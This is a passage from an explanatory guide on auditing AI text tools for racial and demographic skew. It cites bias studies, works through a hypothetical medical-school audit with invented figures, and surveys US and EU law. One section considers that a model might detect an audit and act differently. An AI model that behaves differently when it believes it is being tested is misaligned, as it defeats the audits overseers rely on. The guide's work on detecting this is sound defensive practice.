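The largest of these differences are too big to dismiss as chance, even allowing for the many recommendations Hardy compared. But Hardy used the tool in an unusual way, entering the child's race in the field for a disability and adding blank spaces to the same words to get different plans. The results show that the tool could produce very unequal plans, but not how often it did so for teachers who filled in the form properly.

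Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes a test in which the nonprofit Common Sense Media asked AI tools from Google and MagicSchool to write behaviour plans for an aggressive student. The researchers used the same description each time, 50 times with names typical of White students and 50 times with names typical of Black students. The plans for students with typically Black names were more punitive, but the difference became clear only when the researchers compared many plans. Chalkbeat gives examples but no figures for the size of the gap. Both companies said they couldn't reproduce the finding, although Google switched off its shortcut for generating such plans while it did more testing.

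Race may also affect teaching through other details about a student. *Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) had four models explain science and maths problems to students with different profiles. In all four models, the student's income significantly affected how complex the material was. The models also chose simpler material for students at minority-serving institutions, such as historically Black colleges. An audit that changed only the stated race could therefore miss a disadvantage that falls mainly on Black students.

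## How should a hospital or school audit for representation?

An audit of the people in a tool's text has seven steps:

1. State what the text is for and how a skewed mix of people could do harm.
2. Choose a comparator and justify it.
3. Draw prompts from real use, and run them with the deployed tool's own instructions and settings.
4. Run each prompt several times.
5. Extract each person's group with a method that people have checked.
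6. Report several scores and their uncertainty.
7. Repeat the audit after every model update.

The auditor should also choose the scores and pass marks before she sees any results, or she could pick the ones that make the tool look good. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón et al., 2026) also supports fixing the measures in advance, because researchers who try many and report only the significant ones will end up reporting chance differences.

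This example shows how the steps work at a hypothetical medical school, using invented figures. The school has a tool that writes practice cases for its students. A student types a request such as "a case of heart failure". The school's instructions, which the student doesn't see, tell the model to open every case with the patient's age, sex and race.

### Use, harm and comparator

Each student works through hundreds of these cases. The school worries that students will come to associate a disease with one group and miss it in others, so it needs to count the patients from each group within each disease. A hospital tool that summarises real patients' notes would need a counterfactual audit instead.

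The school could ask students and patients which harms matter most to them, but people may overlook stereotypes they believe. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 500 American adults pairs of everyday situations in which AI agents playing people from different groups had made different choices, and asked which situation more deserved a review. Participants tended to choose situations that were high-stakes or relevant to many people, and the size of the difference between groups mattered less. In one situation, agents playing women were more likely than those playing men to set off a siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another found it realistic. A panel of doctors might also see nothing wrong with a set of lupus cases in which every patient is a Black woman,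 so the school also needs data on who gets the disease.

Because the cases teach students whom to expect in a clinic, the medical school compares them with real patients who have the same disease. It records the source, year and categories of the patient data, and notes any group in which doctors are known to miss the disease. A primary school that audits word problems has no patient data, so it would need to justify a different comparison, perhaps with the population its pupils live among.

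To pass the medical school's audit, each group's share must be within 10 percentage points of its target and at least half of that target.

### Prompts and repeats

The school takes 200 requests at random from last term's logs, leaving out any that already specify the patient's race, and removes personal details. It sends them through the same service that students use, with the same hidden instructions. These include an instruction to state the patient's race, which may change which patients the model writes about. The audit keeps this instruction because it is part of the tool students use.

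Random selection matters because an auditor who keeps rewriting prompts until a skew appears will eventually find one. Alexander and colleagues deliberately searched this way, replacing scenarios in which the groups behaved alike. They found 506 scenarios with a significant difference, but they note that this number doesn't show how common such differences are.

If every case were independent of the others, the margin of error for a group's share would be:

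margin = 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the true share and n is the number of cases. About 95% of estimates fall within the margin. If the true share of Black patients is 13%, the margin is 6.6 percentage points with 100 cases, so the school could easily get an estimate of 7% or 19%. With 1,000 cases, the margin falls to 2.1 points.

But cases from the same request aren't independent evidence about other requests. A thousand answers to "a case of lupus" would show very precisely whom the tool portrays with lupus, and nothing about whom it portrays with heart failure. Even when an audit covers many requests, the answers to each one tend to resemble each other. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the request makes no difference to the patient's group, and 1 if each request always produces the same group. With m cases per request, the number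 of independent cases that n cases are worth is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The table shows the margin in percentage points for a true share of 13%, using 1,000 cases each time. The largest values are rough.

| Source of the 1,000 cases | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests, 100 cases each | 2.1 | 9.5 | 20.8 |
| 200 requests, 5 cases each | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 requests, 1 case each | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

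Models often assign nearly everyone in a role to the same demographic group, so values of ρ close to 1 are realistic. At such values, 1,000 cases from ten requests give about as much information as ten independent cases, so adding new requests reduces the uncertainty more than repeating old ones. The school still needs some repeats, because a single case per request can't show whether the tool always produces the same kind of patient for that request. The school decides on five cases for each of the 200 requests, each generated in a new session.

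These margins apply only to requests like the ones in the logs, in the format the tool uses. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that passing an audit in one format doesn't certify a model for another. When they had models return decisions about applicants through function calls, a structured format that other software can read, the results were much the same as in plain text, but a school that changes its format can't assume that its own results will stay the same.

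### Counting and scoring

A second model extracts each patient's race and quotes the words that support it. To check it, two members of staff label 400 randomly chosen cases without seeing its answers. They find a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.94 for Black patients, which the school can use to correct the count:

corrected count = extracted count × precision / recall

The extractor found 126 Black patients, so the corrected count is 126 × 0.97 / 0.94, or 130. This correction is uncertain because the 400 cases include only about 52 Black patients, which gives the recall a margin of error of six or seven points. The staff could read all 1,000 cases instead, but they would have to do it again for every later audit.

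Auditors should check the extractor again if the school changes the model that writes the cases. Abeliuk and colleagues had people check two models' ratings of 198 answers from GPT-4o mini. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish how reliable the ratings are for the two other chatbots in their study.

Of the tool's 1,000 cases, 130 have Black patients, which matches the school's overall target of 13%. When the school separates out the cases of two diseases that textbooks associate with Black patients, the proportions no longer match the target.

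| Disease | Cases | Black patients | Target | Misrepresentation (points) | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcoidosis or lupus | 100 | 94% | 40% | +54 | 2.35 |
| All others | 900 | 4% | 10% | −6 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 13% | 13% | 0 | 1.00 |

The tool fails. For sarcoidosis and lupus, the share of Black patients is far more than 10 points above the target. For the other diseases, the share is only 6 points below the target, which is within the first pass mark, but it is less than half the target. Sarcoidosis and lupus account for 72% of the Black patients a student meets in these cases, but would account for 31% if the tool matched its targets.

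To calculate margins that account for the resemblance between cases, the school draws 200 requests at random from its 200, with repeats allowed, and keeps the five cases for each request together. It recalculates the shares, repeats the process several thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results. For the other diseases, that range is about 2% to 6%, so chance can't explain the shortfall.

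The school also looks at the five cases from each request as a set. In 17 of the 20 requests about sarcoidosis or lupus, all five patients were Black. The school then repeats the count for sex and for combinations of sex and race. Staff also read a sample of cases to see how the tool portrays each group.

One remedy is to have ordinary software choose each patient's sex and race at random, according to the target shares for the disease, and pass them to the model. This should correct the proportions, but staff would need to read new cases to check that the portrayals haven't become more stereotyped.

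### After an update

The company behind the model may change it even if the school changes nothing. The school should record the model version, the date and its own instructions with every audit, and run another when the model version or instructions change. Reusing the same 200 requests makes the comparison more precise, because differences between requests affect both audits equally. The school should also add some recent requests, since students' needs change.

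Small changes between audits may be due to chance. If a group's true share is 13%, two audits of an unchanged tool, each with 1,000 independent cases, could differ by 3 points. Frequent audits also make false alarms more likely. If each monthly audit has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. The school should confirm any apparent change with a fresh set of cases before acting on it.

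### Does the audit resemble real use?

The audit's requests come from real students, so none of them looks much like a bias test. To check whether looking like one would change the results, the school can run all 200 requests in two more versions, one beginning "Demographic bias test:" and the other "Formatting test:". If only the first label changes the racial mix by more than the difference between two runs of the original requests, mentioning bias affects whom the tool writes about, though not necessarily because the model detected a test. If neither label changes the mix that much, the model may be insensitive to the labels, or it may have detected a test in every version.

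A placebo comparison checks the analysis. The school repeatedly splits the ordinary requests into two random halves, pretends that one half had a label, and looks for a difference between the halves. If many more than 5% of the splits show a significant difference, the analysis is producing too many false alarms, perhaps because it treats the five answers to each request as independent. A good result means that the analysis rarely finds differences that aren't there, but it doesn't show that the model behaves normally during an audit.

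Auditors can check what their method might miss by planting a disparity, as Vohra and Ravikiran did in their rankings. A colleague copies the 900 cases about other diseases and changes 27 patients in the copy from White to Black, which raises the share of Black patients from 4% to 7%. An auditor who doesn't know about the change then repeats the extraction and scoring. If she finds a rise of about 3 points, the method can detect a difference of that size. The colleague changes the text rather than the numbers in a spreadsheet so that the check tests the extractor as well as the statistics. Like a placebo test, this check can't show whether the model treats the audit differently from ordinary use.

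The most informative check is to compare the audit's cases with those students received. The school runs the extractor on its own computers and releases only totals, leaving out very small groups, so that nobody has to read students' conversations. If both sets of cases show the same mix, the audit probably reflects ordinary use. If they differ, the cause could be framing, a model update or something a student typed earlier in the conversation. The school also needs more than the 200 cases it gets from one answer to each request, because with that number the margin of error for a 13% share would be 4.7 percentage points.

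### Prepared prompts or real conversations?

A prepared audit holds the requests constant, and a school can run it before students use the tool. Real conversations are harder to compare because each request happens once, in its own context, and the mix of requests keeps changing. If the share of Black patients in the model's answers rises during a term, the model may have changed, or students may have reached the lecture on lupus, which is more common among Black people. A new tool has no logs, so the school could start with requests that teachers expect students to make and replace them with real ones after the first term. For a tool already in use, the best plan is a prepared audit built from logged requests, with a check against real answers.

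Abeliuk and colleagues argue that most audits leave out the person asking. In what they call a third-person audit, the researcher studies how a model describes or judges somebody else. They propose situated interaction auditing, in which the request stays the same and only signals about the user change, such as names, writing style, dialect, or an explicit statement like "I go to church". The auditor then compares the answers on measures including tone, vocabulary and coverage of the necessary information.

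One study used Chilean names to test whether models' advice varied with the user's name. The researchers sent three models requests for advice in Spanish on nine topics, each beginning with the name of one of 118 invented users. Most differences were small and not statistically significant. The clearest were in advice about employment, but they depended on the model. GPT-4o mini's answers were 0.48 standard deviations more positive for users whose names suggested high social status, while Qwen-2.5's were 0.37 standard deviations more positive for users with low-status names. Qwen-3.6's tone showed no significant difference. The researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons across all the topics, models and measures, so some of the significant results may be due to chance.

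The proposal addresses a real gap, but the researchers wrote the requests and sent each one as a single message rather than studying real interactions. They explain that large collections of real conversations lack demographic information about users, and that gathering it raises consent problems and could make users identifiable. Their method also measures how a model treats the user, not whom it writes about.

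A school could combine the two by changing the student's name in the tool's account settings and counting the patients again. If students called María get more Hispanic patients than students called Emily, an overall count would not show the difference. This test matters most for assistants that remember names and earlier conversations, because an audit that uses only fresh sessions can't detect the effects of that stored information.

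### What the law requires

As of December 2026, neither the US health non-discrimination rule on decision tools nor the EU's AI Act explicitly requires a hospital or school to check who appears in generated text.

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 federal regulation, *45 CFR 92.210*, applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". Hospitals and other covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use any of those characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The regulation doesn't require a particular test.

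The law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* quotes the rule's definition of such a tool, which covers anything a health organisation uses "to support clinical decision-making", even a paper flowchart for triage. The practice-case tool probably falls outside this definition, because nobody uses its invented patients to make decisions about a real patient's care. The duty to identify tools also concerns the characteristics a tool takes as input, not those of the patients it invents. A triage assistant that takes a patient's race as input is much more likely to be covered. To check that assistant for discrimination, a hospital should test its advice about real patients rather than count invented ones.

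The 2024 rule's section on decision tools remains in force. In October 2025, a federal court struck down several other provisions, but only to the extent that they treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. The US Department of Health and Human Services confirmed in its *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) that the rest of the rule still applies.

The EU's AI Act places extensive duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, but these don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The European Commission (2025) has proposed changing the Act's list of product laws as part of a reform of medical device rules, so the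 duties for medical devices could change again.

In education, the Act's high-risk uses are deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education they should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would include software that proposes grades counting towards a final result, but generally not tutoring or feedback that only helps students improve. Having a teacher approve every grade wouldn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. The Commission published the draft on 19 May and, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy, plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

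Under the draft, a tool that writes practice cases would probably not be high-risk. It is less clear whether one that writes graded exams would be. The draft exempts software that corrects an exam's wording because a teacher has already written the exam, and that reasoning wouldn't cover software that writes the questions.

Even for a high-risk system, the Act requires data to be representative, not generated text. Article 10, in the copy published by the data-protection firm DATUREX, requires the data used to train and test such a system to be "sufficiently representative", including of the people on whom it will be used. For exam software, those people are the students rather than the patients in the questions. Providers must also look for biases in the data that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. A skewed set of exam patients might reflect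 such a bias, but the Act doesn't set a target for the mix of patients.

The health uses on the Act's list include classifying emergency calls and deciding which to answer first. The same distinction applies to these uses, because the concern is how the system treats real callers.

The 2026 regulation makes some audits easier. Its new Article 4a lets hospitals and schools use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data won't do. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. The article does not require organisations that only use an AI system to look for bias. Auditors don't need this permission to count invented patients, who aren't real people, but they would need it to link the cases to the ethnicity of the students who requested them.
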